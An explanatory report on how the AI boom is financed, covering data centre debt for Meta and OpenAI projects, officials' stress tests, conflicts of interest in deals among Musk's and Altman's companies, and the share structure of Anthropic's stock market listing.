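Hyperion is still under construction. In July 2026 Meta repeated the arrangement for a $14 billion campus in El Paso, Texas, this time with funds managed by BlackRock. Their vehicle, Sopaipilla Investor, had to pay about 7.5% on $12.5 billion of bonds, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Pays 7.5% on $12.5 Billion Data Centre Debt*. Investors ordered only 1.6 times the amount on sale, which The Business Times' *BlackRock raises US$12.5 billion of debt for Meta data centre* attributes to a glut of such bonds and growing doubts about whether data centres will pay off.

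### If the tenant leaves early

A first lease on a data centre used to last 10 to 15 years. Some now last only four, because tenants fear the chips will become obsolete or that AI will not be profitable, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). A lender waiting 20 years for repayment needs more than four years of rent. The usual solution is a *residual value guarantee*, in which the tenant promises that if it leaves and the building is then worth less than an agreed amount, it will pay the difference.

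Suppose a financing vehicle borrows $100 million to build a data centre. A tenant leases it for four years at $10 million a year and guarantees that the building will be worth at least $92 million when the lease ends. The tenant leaves at the end of the lease, when the vehicle still owes its lenders $90 million.

| Building is worth | Tenant pays under guarantee | Lenders receive | Left for the vehicle's owners | Lenders' loss with no guarantee |
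|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110 million | $0 | $90 million | $20 million | $0 |
| $70 million | $22 million | $90 million | $2 million | $20 million |
| $30 million | $62 million | $90 million | $2 million | $60 million |

The lenders get their money back in every row, so the tenant bears the fall in value. In the last row, the tenant has paid $102 million ($40 million in rent and $62 million under the guarantee) for four years in a building that cost $100 million. The short lease lets the tenant leave cheaply when other companies want the building, but not when demand has collapsed.

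Meta's position at Hyperion is similar. If it left after four years and the campus had become worthless, it could owe $12.31 billion in rent and up to $28 billion under the guarantee, though the guaranteed amount falls over time. The leases can run for up to 20 years, and the guarantee covers the first 16, which should include every date on which Meta could decline to renew. Payment under the guarantee also depends on other conditions. Perera (2026), in *THE CLOCKS ON ONE BUILDING*, reports that the rating agency S&P expects the guarantee to repay the remaining debt in most plausible cases. S&P lists the bondholders' lack of a direct claim on the buildings as a weakness.

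Rating agencies disagree about how to count the guarantee against Meta. S&P adds nothing to Meta's debt for it, because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount. Accounting rules let a tenant leave the guarantee off its balance sheet until payment is "probable", and ignore later rent until renewal is "reasonably certain". Moody's says that the accounting does not match the likely economics, and that it may adjust its measure of such companies' debt. The weakness in S&P's approach is that an appraisal assumes someone else would want the campus. Meta might well leave for something better while demand was strong, in which case S&P would be right, but if it left because AI had fallen short of expectations across the industry, the appraisal would be out of date.

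### From customers to bondholders

The money that repays the two sets of lenders passes through these hands:

- **Stargate:** AI customers → OpenAI → Oracle → the owner of the building → banks and other lenders
- **Hyperion:** advertisers → Meta → the joint venture → Beignet Investor → bondholders

Advertising brought in $55.0 billion of Meta's $56.3 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Hyperion's bondholders are therefore relying on Facebook and Instagram advertising for repayment, and they could be repaid in full even if Meta's AI products earned nothing.

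Stargate's lenders rely on Oracle. If OpenAI missed its payments, Oracle would still have to pay rent on the buildings and make payments on its own bonds, and would have to find other customers for the chips. Oracle's shareholders would take the first losses. Landlords and their banks would be at risk only if Oracle also could not pay, and they could then look for a new tenant. Nvidia plays a similar part for OpenAI in Ohio. Both companies have better credit than OpenAI and take on the risk of its failure in return for sales.

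### Who holds the debt

Banks usually provide the construction loans and then try to sell part of them to other lenders. The Hyperion bonds instead went straight to investment managers. PIMCO, the largest bond manager, bought about $18 billion, or two thirds of the issue, and BlackRock's funds bought more than $3 billion. These firms invest for clients including pension funds, insurers and individual savers. The bonds rose to 110 cents on the dollar soon after the sale but had fallen to 94.4 cents by September 2026, which left PIMCO with a paper loss of about $1 billion.

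Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies instead of buying traded bonds, have also become important lenders. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* cites an OECD estimate that the share of private credit financing AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Some of these funds have since become choosier about data centre deals, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*.

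The Bank of England adds that most of the long-term debt so far has paid for buildings. Lending against chips is riskier because chips wear out or become outdated much sooner than buildings. JP Morgan thinks AI chips may need over $2 trillion of funding in five years. SpaceX borrowed $32 billion in November 2026 to get access to chips.

A bond fund that buys into a private offering receives documents the public never sees. Everyone else has to rely on Meta's accounts and S&P's summary of its rating. Moody's complained that disclosures by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle "may not show the full picture". It counted $969 billion of lease commitments at the five companies at the end of 2025, more than two thirds of it not yet on their balance sheets. Lenders to Stargate sites face a further problem, because the sites' rent ultimately depends on OpenAI, which publishes no accounts.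 A member of a pension scheme that invests through a bond fund may know only the fund's name.

### Electricity customers and taxpayers

Hyperion also needs power stations, which other electricity customers may end up paying for. In August 2025 Louisiana's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices, voted 4–1 to let the utility Entergy Louisiana build three gas plants for the campus at a cost of about $3.2 billion. Meta agreed to pay for the plants under a 15-year contract, but gas plants usually run for 30 years or more. Entergy's other customers will also share the cost of a transmission line estimated at $550 million.

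If Entergy recovers the cost of the plants evenly over 30 years, about $1.6 billion will remain when Meta's contract ends. If Meta did not renew and no other large user replaced it, that would average about $1,450 for each of Entergy Louisiana's roughly 1.1 million customers, before interest and profit, though large industrial users would pay much more than households. Entergy argues that Meta's contribution to shared costs will leave its other customers better off, which is quite possible if Meta stays. Consumer groups objected that Meta, unlike those customers, can leave. Meta must pay under a guarantee if it leaves its buildings early, but that money goes to the bondholders, and electricity customers have no claim on it.

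Taxpayers also contribute through a 2024 Louisiana law that exempts large data centres from sales tax on their equipment for 20 years. The state's rate is 5%, so it forgoes $500 million in tax on every $10 billion of chips, and Meta will have to replace the chips several times in that period. Supporters reply that without the law Meta would have built elsewhere and Louisiana would have collected nothing. Meta says the campus will support more than 500 permanent jobs.

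### What officials think could happen

In its July 2026 report, the Bank of England modelled a sudden loss of confidence in AI's profits. It assumed that US shares fell by 45% over six quarters, that the extra interest companies pay compared with governments rose by 3.5 percentage points, and that the dollar weakened for a long time. In the model, UK output was 2.2 percentage points lower as a result. Higher borrowing costs caused about half of that reduction and falling share prices just over a third. The Bank judged that UK banks could cope, because they had already passed tests of harsher scenarios.

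The exercise tested a hypothetical scenario and did not estimate the likelihood of a crash. It also found that markets for British and American government debt kept working well, and the Bank of England said the consequences could have been more serious otherwise. Continued stability in those markets looks less certain now. By late November, government bond yields in several rich countries had reached their highest levels in nearly two decades, according to the next edition of the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

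The same rise in borrowing costs would hurt the holders of data centre debt even if every tenant kept paying. This estimate treats the Hyperion bonds as a 20-year loan that Beignet repays in equal instalments. If investors began to demand 3.5 points more interest, the price would fall from 100 cents on the dollar to about 77, a paper loss of roughly $6 billion on $27.3 billion of bonds. Investors who could wait until 2049 would lose nothing in the end, but a fund whose clients wanted their money back would have to sell at the lower price.

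*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund (IMF) review of 14 circular spending deals made since 2023. Investors put in about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, and received promises of $1.4 trillion in future sales. If a financed company got into trouble, its investors would lose some of those sales and part of their investment at the same time, and its debt would lose value.

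The IMF also tested the world's banks against a downturn set off by an AI slowdown and fragile bond markets, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Most held up, but banks with 22% of global banking assets ended with weak capital, up from 18% in the 2025 test. The 22% figure reflects the whole downturn, not just losses on AI loans. In a milder IMF scenario from January 2026, disappointment over AI would lower global growth that year by 0.4 percentage points, according to StartupTalky's *IMF Cautions World*.

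The IMF's tone has changed because the boom is now financed differently. Realtid's *IMF* reports that in October 2025 the fund's chief economist said the boom relied mainly on equity, so a crash need not spread through the financial system. A year later the five big cloud and data centre companies issued 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024. The Bank of England now puts their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

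Recent events give some support to the calmer view. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, and other markets barely moved. But share prices partly recovered and no large tenant missed a payment, so the week did not show whether the debt could withstand a lasting fall in share prices or a missed payment.

### The backstop dispute

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance its chips. Asked what governments could do, she spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She said such a guarantee would make borrowing cheaper and let a project carry more debt.

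Her reasoning was financially sound. Suppose lenders will cover 60% of a $10 billion project at 9% interest if only OpenAI's promise backs the loan, and 85% at 6% if the US government guarantees it. The owners' contribution falls from $4 billion to $1.5 billion. Yearly interest falls from $540 million to $510 million, even though they borrow $2.5 billion more. The government would carry most of the risk and, unless it charged for the guarantee, receive none of the profit.

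Critics took the remark as an advance request for a bailout. Friar wrote the same evening that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop" and that the word had "muddied the point", which was that government and industry both had a part in building up American capacity. The next day David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other companies would replace any that failed. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. But he said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories.

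The correction was accurate, but OpenAI had asked for other kinds of government help. Nine days before Friar spoke, it wrote to the White House proposing to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. It also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for companies that make equipment such as transformers. On a $10 billion data centre, a 35% credit could be worth up to $3.5 billion, and the government would pay it whether the project succeeded or failed. In August 2026, Nvidia gave OpenAI a guarantee much like the one Friar had described.

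Governments already subsidise data centres in less visible ways. A federal tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year, which delays their tax bills. The US Department of Energy lent $1 billion in November 2025 to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which will supply power for Microsoft's data centres. Neither measure obliges the government to repay the debts of OpenAI or its landlords.

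Sacks refused a bailout on the grounds that the country would still have other AI companies. That addresses the worry about losing the technology, but a government in a crisis would be more likely to worry about the lenders. Data centre debt has spread to banks, insurers and pension funds, which makes the pressure to protect lenders harder to resist than it was when he spoke. Vamvakidis and Wu also warn that high public debt and borrowing costs leave governments much less room to support the economy than in past shocks.

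## Deals with executives on both sides

A lender that doubts OpenAI can refuse the loan or ask for a guarantee, because the two sides have different managers and owners. That protection weakens when one person has influence over both sides. Elon Musk has merged companies he controls and moved money between them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owns stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI.

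### How the conflict works

Suppose an executive owns 20% of one company and 50% of another. The first company pays the second $10 billion for a business that is worth only $8 billion. The executive loses 20% of the $2 billion overpayment through the first company and gains 50% of it through the second, for a net gain of

(50% − 20%) × $2 billion = $600 million.

The buyer's other shareholders lose $1.6 billion, and the seller's other shareholders gain $1 billion. An executive who owned the same percentage of both companies would gain nothing from a wrong price. The conflict can arise without bad faith, because the negotiators for both sides may answer to the same boss.

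The simplest safeguard is *recusal*, in which the conflicted person stays out of both the negotiation and the decision. Independent directors then take over, usually as a special committee with its own lawyers and the power to reject the deal. The committee may pay an investment bank for a *fairness opinion*, a letter stating whether the price is fair from a financial point of view. Shareholders may also vote on the deal. Their vote offers more protection if it counts only people with no interest in the other company, since a conflicted executive may otherwise have enough votes to approve the deal alone. Disclosure lets shareholders check whether the other safeguards were real.

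Tesla, the carmaker Elon Musk runs, bought the solar company SolarCity in 2016, when he owned about 22% of each. Shareholders sued, arguing that Tesla had used no independent committee and that Musk had pushed the deal through to rescue his investment. The courts upheld the purchase as fair after years of litigation, and Tesla's directors settled the claims against them for $60 million, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's Public Endorsement Of SpaceX-Tesla Merger Worries Insiders*.

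### X joins xAI

Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023. In March 2025 it bought his social network X, formerly Twitter, for $33 billion in shares (Fortune, 2026). Musk announced the price himself and valued xAI at $80 billion. X's shareholders therefore received 33 ÷ 113, or about 29%, of the merged company. Musk reportedly told xAI's investors about the deal without asking for their approval.

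No outside investor paid cash at those prices as part of the merger. In autumn 2024, Fidelity valued its X shares at nearly 80% less than it had paid for them, implying that X was worth roughly $10 billion. At that value, X's shareholders would have deserved only 11% of the merged company. Investors had become more optimistic by the time of the merger, and X had reportedly just sold new shares at a valuation of about $32 billion, although Musk was one of the buyers. If the merger overvalued X, xAI investors and staff who owned no X shares bore the cost. Fidelity owned shares in both companies, so the price mattered less to it.

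### Tesla invests in xAI

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders held a non-binding vote on whether the board should be able to invest in xAI. About 1.06 billion votes were in favour and 916.3 million against, according to Storyboard18, but the proposal failed because Tesla's bylaws treat abstentions as votes against. Musk owned more than 400 million Tesla shares at the time. If he voted them in favour, most of the other votes cast were against.

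Tesla agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI on 16 January 2026. It told shareholders that it had invested on the same market terms as the other investors in the round, who included Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority and Nvidia. Their participation makes this the best-supported price in any of xAI's deals. Electrek (2026), a news site that covers electric vehicles, argued that the price mattered less than whether Tesla should have invested in Musk's private company while its shareholders were suing him over xAI.

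Tesla's board approved the investment. The company's policy also requires its audit committee to approve any deal above $120,000 in which a director or senior officer has a material interest. Tesla says in its *Form 10-K/A*, an amendment to its annual report, that three of the committee's four members, or funds connected to them, have invested in businesses tied to other Tesla directors or to Tesla itself. The board decided that these investments were too small to affect the members' independence. The passage does not name the businesses or give the amounts, so shareholders cannot use it to check the board's judgement.

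On 2 February, 17 days after Tesla signed, SpaceX bought xAI, and Tesla's right to buy xAI shares became a right to buy SpaceX shares. In March, Tesla paid $2 billion for about 19 million shares, or roughly $105 each, adjusted for a later share split. At SpaceX's listing price of $135, the shares were worth about $2.56 billion, a paper gain for Tesla's shareholders on a deal that had failed to win their approval.

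In the 2024 lawsuit that Electrek mentioned, pension funds from Rhode Island and Cleveland sued Musk in Delaware, partly over his AI work outside Tesla. It was a *derivative* suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. Tesla later moved its legal home to Texas. On 13 April 2026, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed the case because shareholders had approved a bylaw that sends such suits to Texas courts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026). She did not decide whether Musk had wronged Tesla. *Tesla Investors Press Del. High Court To Keep Cases In State* (Corso, 2026) reported that in September the investors asked the Delaware Supreme Court to keep the cases in the state.

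Texas lets companies limit derivative suits to investors who own at least 3% of the shares, which at Tesla means more than 112 million shares. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) concluded that only Musk owns enough, but Tesla's filing lists BlackRock at about 5%, based on a 2024 figure. Large index-fund managers rarely sue, though, and the pension funds that do sue own far less. It is unclear whether the 3% rule would apply to the Delaware cases if they moved to Texas, and Lawrence Hamermesh, a law professor at Widener University, declined to predict how a Texas court would rule.

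### SpaceX buys xAI

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, paid for xAI entirely in shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to people quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Harici, a Turkish news site, reported that SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors that SpaceX shares would be priced at $527 and that xAI shareholders would receive one for about every seven xAI shares.

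SpaceX's existing shareholders kept 80% of the merged company. If xAI had been worth $150 billion, a fair split would have given them 87%, and the deal would have transferred $80 billion from them to xAI's shareholders. The terms look better for SpaceX's shareholders when judged by the two companies' previous valuations. Investors had last valued SpaceX at $800 billion and xAI at a reported $230 billion, and a merger at those prices would have given xAI's shareholders 22% instead of 20%.

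Musk ran both companies, and because SpaceX was private, it did not have to publish how its directors had reached the price when it announced the deal. Law360 (2026) reported that each side had its own law firm, but separate lawyers are a weaker safeguard than separate decision makers. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' legal risks, cites the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who observed that a public-company merger of this kind would normally involve a special committee, fairness opinions, a shareholder vote and detailed disclosure, and that someone who disliked it would probably sue.

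xAI's investors and lenders gained the most security. They had been relying on a company with billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). After the merger they could rely on SpaceX's launch and satellite income as well. SpaceX's other shareholders took on xAI's debts and the cost of competing with OpenAI and Anthropic.

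Like Musk, Antonio Gracias had interests on both sides. Gracias, a SpaceX director, founded the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, which had invested in both companies and leases computing equipment to xAI. Three leases commit xAI's subsidiaries to pay Valor $20.2 billion in total, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. The Star's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links* (2026) reports that SpaceX treats some of these arrangements as "failed" sales, which means accounting rules treat the money the seller received as a loan because the seller has not given up the equipment.

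Both sets of shareholders later gained from the merged company's rise in value. The $527 share price became $105.40 after the share split, and SpaceX listed at $135, 28% higher. It has also rented much of its AI computing capacity to Anthropic, which in hindsight supports a higher price for xAI. But this rise in value does not show that the owners divided the company fairly in February.

### SpaceX's listing

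SpaceX sold shares to the public at $135 each in June 2026, raising $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion in the largest US listing ever, according to The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026). This time the price had to attract outside buyers. The shares closed 19% higher on the first day, Michigan Public (2026) reported. According to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI*, they reached about $225 within days but had fallen by about a third, to about $148, by mid-September, which was still above the listing price.

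Outside investors helped set the price but gained very little control. Musk owns just under half of SpaceX but kept 82% of the votes, because his Class B shares carry ten votes each. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. He owns about 94% of that class, so in practice he cannot be removed without his consent. SpaceX is a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, so it does not need a majority of independent directors. Reuters found that the board includes people tied to Tesla, Google and venture firms that have backed Musk for years. One of them, Ira Ehrenpreis, also sits on Tesla's board.

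SpaceX's charter allows Musk to compete with the company and to offer business opportunities to his other companies first. SpaceX and Tesla are working together on two projects, Macrohard and Terafab, but have not settled the financial terms.

As part of its listing, SpaceX said it would adopt a written policy on deals with directors, senior officers and large shareholders. The policy would require the audit committee to review these deals and bar any member with an interest in a deal from voting on it, but it came too late to cover the xAI merger.

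SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds and owned no SpaceX shares, complained to the SEC four days after trading began. It said SpaceX's prospectus failed to mention that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March, or that Musk had described xAI as "being rebuilt from the foundations up". According to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), SOC also asked why SpaceX had not discussed testing whether xAI's assets had lost value. The SEC declined to comment.

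Even a thorough impairment test could not show whether SpaceX overpaid. Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX combined their accounts as if they had always been one business. Under that method, the buyer records the acquired assets at their old book values, so SpaceX does not record the $250 billion price as an asset it might later have to write down.

SpaceX restricts how shareholders can bring claims against it by requiring disputes to go to a Texas business court or arbitration and by barring class actions, in which many investors sue together. Lawyers expect challenges to these terms, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*.

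In October 2026 Musk told investors that SpaceX and Tesla were considering a much larger deal, a merger that would create a company worth about $3.5 trillion. Both had formed special committees, and Musk said he could not take part in their discussions. His stakes, nearly 20% of Tesla and almost 50% of SpaceX, are close to those in the invented example above. If the terms moved $10 billion from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's, he would lose about $2 billion and gain almost $5 billion. His public support for the merger alarmed some of the people involved, who feared it would remind a court of SolarCity. Formally, the safeguards missing from the SolarCity deal are now in place, but the committee members still sit on boards that Musk dominates.

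### Altman's outside holdings

Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, although AFP's *OpenAI* notes that he has an indirect interest through the start-up investor Y Combinator. His fortune comes mostly from other investments. On 12 May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo presented a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

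Three holdings made up almost all of the total: $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant; $633 million in the payments company Stripe; and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-ageing drugs. His stake in the chip maker Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million. The list also included the social network Reddit, whose shares he had sold by the end of 2025, and four smaller technology and drug companies.

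A smaller deal can create a larger conflict of interest. OpenAI's computing deal with Cerebras was worth $10 billion, but even if it had tripled Cerebras's value, Altman would have gained about $6 million. Helion has no revenue, so a promise from OpenAI could greatly change what investors will pay for it. The House Oversight Committee (2026) cites a report that Altman proposed an OpenAI investment of about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. If the $1.7 billion figure for his stake reflects the previous valuation of $5.4 billion, he owns about 31% of Helion, and the investment would have added about $9 billion to his stake on paper. The report describes only a proposal.

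In late 2022, by his own testimony, Altman asked OpenAI's directors to look into a partnership with Helion and vouched for the deal. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" when the companies signed an agreement on future energy supplies in 2024. He left Helion's board in March 2026 as the two companies discussed a larger deal. GeekWire reported that he acknowledged spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI on securing energy and computing, which he did while chairing Helion's board.

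Recusal from signing a deal does not undo an executive's earlier recommendation of it. By 2024 OpenAI's chief executive had already told the directors that Helion was a good partner, and the staff who negotiated with Helion still worked for him. An employee who thought the price was too high would have had to tell him that one of his largest investments was worth less than he hoped. The House committee's letter describes a similar worry over the $500 million proposal. Some employees reportedly avoided a chat channel about it because they feared their comments might end up in court.

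Altman's Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million when the company listed in March 2024, and two months later OpenAI agreed to a content partnership with Reddit. Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that other people were in the room and that the board would approve any final terms, and called this a "standard corporate recusal". A recused executive ordinarily does not negotiate, however. The board can reject a bad deal, but the directors see only the terms that the negotiator brings them.

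OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, testified in court that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his investments, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*. Altman had recused himself from the recent Helion talks.

### The inquiries into Altman

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked Altman for a briefing and for OpenAI's documents on conflicts of interest since 2015, with a deadline of 22 May. Comer noted reports that the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had known little about his investments, and that the new board had created an audit committee to review conflicts but had not disclosed the details. He wanted to know whether charitable money was raising the value of executives' other companies.

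Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine Altman's conflicts before OpenAI sold shares to the public. They argued that because he owned no OpenAI stock directly, his finances depended little on its success. They said the matter concerned them because their states' pension funds invest in the stock market and would be exposed to OpenAI if it listed. The SEC declined to comment.

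Politics may have influenced the timing. Comer had supported Musk's work to cut government spending, and the attorneys general wrote while Musk's lawsuit was on trial. But the figures came from a court exhibit, and OpenAI's first board had raised similar concerns in 2023, long before the trial.

Neither request has led to a publicly reported finding. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, June 2026) reports an investigation by 42 attorneys general into user safety, data and child protection, not Altman's investments. The jury in Musk's case did not rule on those investments either.

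### What outsiders can check

The table compares the main deals by the evidence available to people outside the companies.

| Deal | Independent evidence on price | Known safeguards | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI buys X, 2025 | No outside cash in the merger | Investors reportedly not asked | Musk's announcement |
| Tesla invests in xAI, 2026 | Other investors in the same round | Board approval, audit committee policy, earlier non-binding vote | Filings by Tesla and SpaceX |
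| SpaceX buys xAI, 2026 | Previous funding rounds | Separate law firms | Press reports, later SpaceX's prospectus |
| SpaceX lists, 2026 | Public investors | SEC review of the prospectus, new audit committee policy | Prospectus and share price |
| OpenAI and Helion, 2024 | None published | Altman's recusal, by his account | Altman's testimony |
| OpenAI and Reddit, 2024 | None published | Board approval of final terms, by Altman's account | Altman's testimony |

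Tesla's dealings with xAI are the easiest to check because two listed companies now report them. Tesla recorded $430.1 million of revenue from xAI in 2025, mostly from large batteries, while SpaceX reported that xAI's purchases from Tesla that year were $506 million. The figures may differ because the two companies can record the same order in different periods, but investors can see the difference and ask about it.

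Altman gave his account under oath, and Musk's lawyer cross-examined him on it. His testimony is therefore stronger evidence than a press release, but outsiders have no minutes or contracts to compare it with. OpenAI's own prospectus would provide some of this information, because a company that goes public must describe recent deals in which its senior officers have a material interest. SpaceX's list of such deals went back to January 2023, so a similar one from OpenAI should cover the 2024 Helion agreement. It could still omit most of the other companies, because the SEC's rules generally exclude a conflict that arises only from owning less than 10% of the other company, which was probably true of Altman's stakes in Stripe, Reddit and Cerebras.

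## Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic has published a prospectus, and its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. Its founders and a trust keep control of the company however many shares the public buys. OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus.

### The offering

On 18 November Anthropic priced 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). This broke the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, but raised both the number of shares and the price because demand was strong. It also gave its banks 30 days to buy another 147 million shares, worth $12.2 billion.

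Anthropic sold 956 million of the shares itself, which brought in about $79.4 billion before fees. Its seven co-founders sold the rest, about $280 million worth each.

Most headlines, including Dina's (2026) *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, gave a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) also gave a lower figure of $1.1 trillion. The two figures differ because they count different shares.

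| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that existed after the sale | 13.2 billion | $1.10 trillion |
| Plus employees' options and unvested stock | 16.0 billion | $1.33 trillion |
| Plus shares set aside for future awards | 18.1 billion | $1.50 trillion |

The highest figure includes about 2 billion shares that Anthropic has not promised to anyone. Price per share is a better measure of the change. Investors in the May funding round paid $58.90 a share, adjusted for a later split, and buyers in November paid 41% more.

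Anthropic plans to spend the money on general business needs, including computing, and on taxes due when employees receive stock, according to The Tribune's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026).

### The $26 billion placement

Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors outside the public offering. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* lists Google and Nvidia at $10 billion each, AMD at $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft at $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC at $500 million. Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO* reported that the filing did not break down the total by buyer. TSMC's board separately approved an investment of up to $500 million, which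 is consistent with the Financial Express figure.

The seven buyers agreed to take Class N shares, which carry votes only after a sale to an unaffiliated investor. They would receive the shares immediately after the public offering, subject to conditions. If they paid the public price, they received about 313 million shares, or 2.4% of the company.

The seven suppliers announced their commitment on 10 November, eight days before Anthropic set the price. Such early commitments reassure other investors that a sale will succeed, although a price that strategic investors accept is weaker evidence of value. The suppliers provided about a quarter of the combined $107.3 billion, and the public offering raised the rest. Investors reportedly ordered about six times the shares on sale, so the price did not depend on the suppliers alone.

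Anthropic raised about $105 billion for itself from the two sales, and much of that will probably pay for computing. The full amount would cover roughly 18 months of its compute commitments at the rate due in the year to September 2027.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic has five classes of stock. Three of them carry no claim on the company's value, and the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on value | Votes |
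|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F | The seven founders, through one share | No | 50.1% on almost all general shareholder matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one share | No | Elects the directors who make up a majority of the board |
| N | Strategic investors and Anthropic's charitable fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |
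| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only |

The founders hold the Class F share through Founder LLC. Any four of the seven can decide how to vote it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. New share issues cannot dilute it. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) notes that founders can give away 98% of their shares and keep their say over the Class F vote. The seven owned about 13% of the company after the listing. If they all gave away 98% of their shares, they would own about 0.25% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the votes.

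Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to make its directors weigh the public interest when a decision could have effects far beyond the company. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. When Anthropic published its S-1, the trust had four members and one empty seat:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
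- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security

None of the four made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body.

The Class E shares give employees votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Those shares carry no votes, so managers cannot use the fund to increase their own power.

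The 980 million Class A shares in the offering carry about 6.6% of the general vote, close to their 7.4% of the company's value. This estimate is based on a Class A total of about 7.4 billion shares, inferred from each founder's 3.2% of the class. But Class A holders cannot form a majority, even if they all vote together.

### Who wins three votes

The trust alone elects three of the seven directors. Three more are elected by a general vote, which four founders can win with the Class F share even if every other shareholder objects. The founders' Class A shares add another 11% if all seven founders agree. The public's votes decide the election only when the founders are deadlocked. If Class A then splits 60 to 40, the Class F votes split the same way, and the candidate with 60% wins.

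The seventh seat gives the trust its majority. The trust nominates that director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment and to any removal, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The founders will probably control the committee. Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it, using an exemption from Nasdaq's independent committee rules for "controlled companies", according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* The trust could not remove a seventh director who sided with the founders unless the committee consented.

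An empty trust seat on the board would also favour the founders. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found in October that the trust had filled only three of its four seats. The board therefore had three directors from the trust and three others, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

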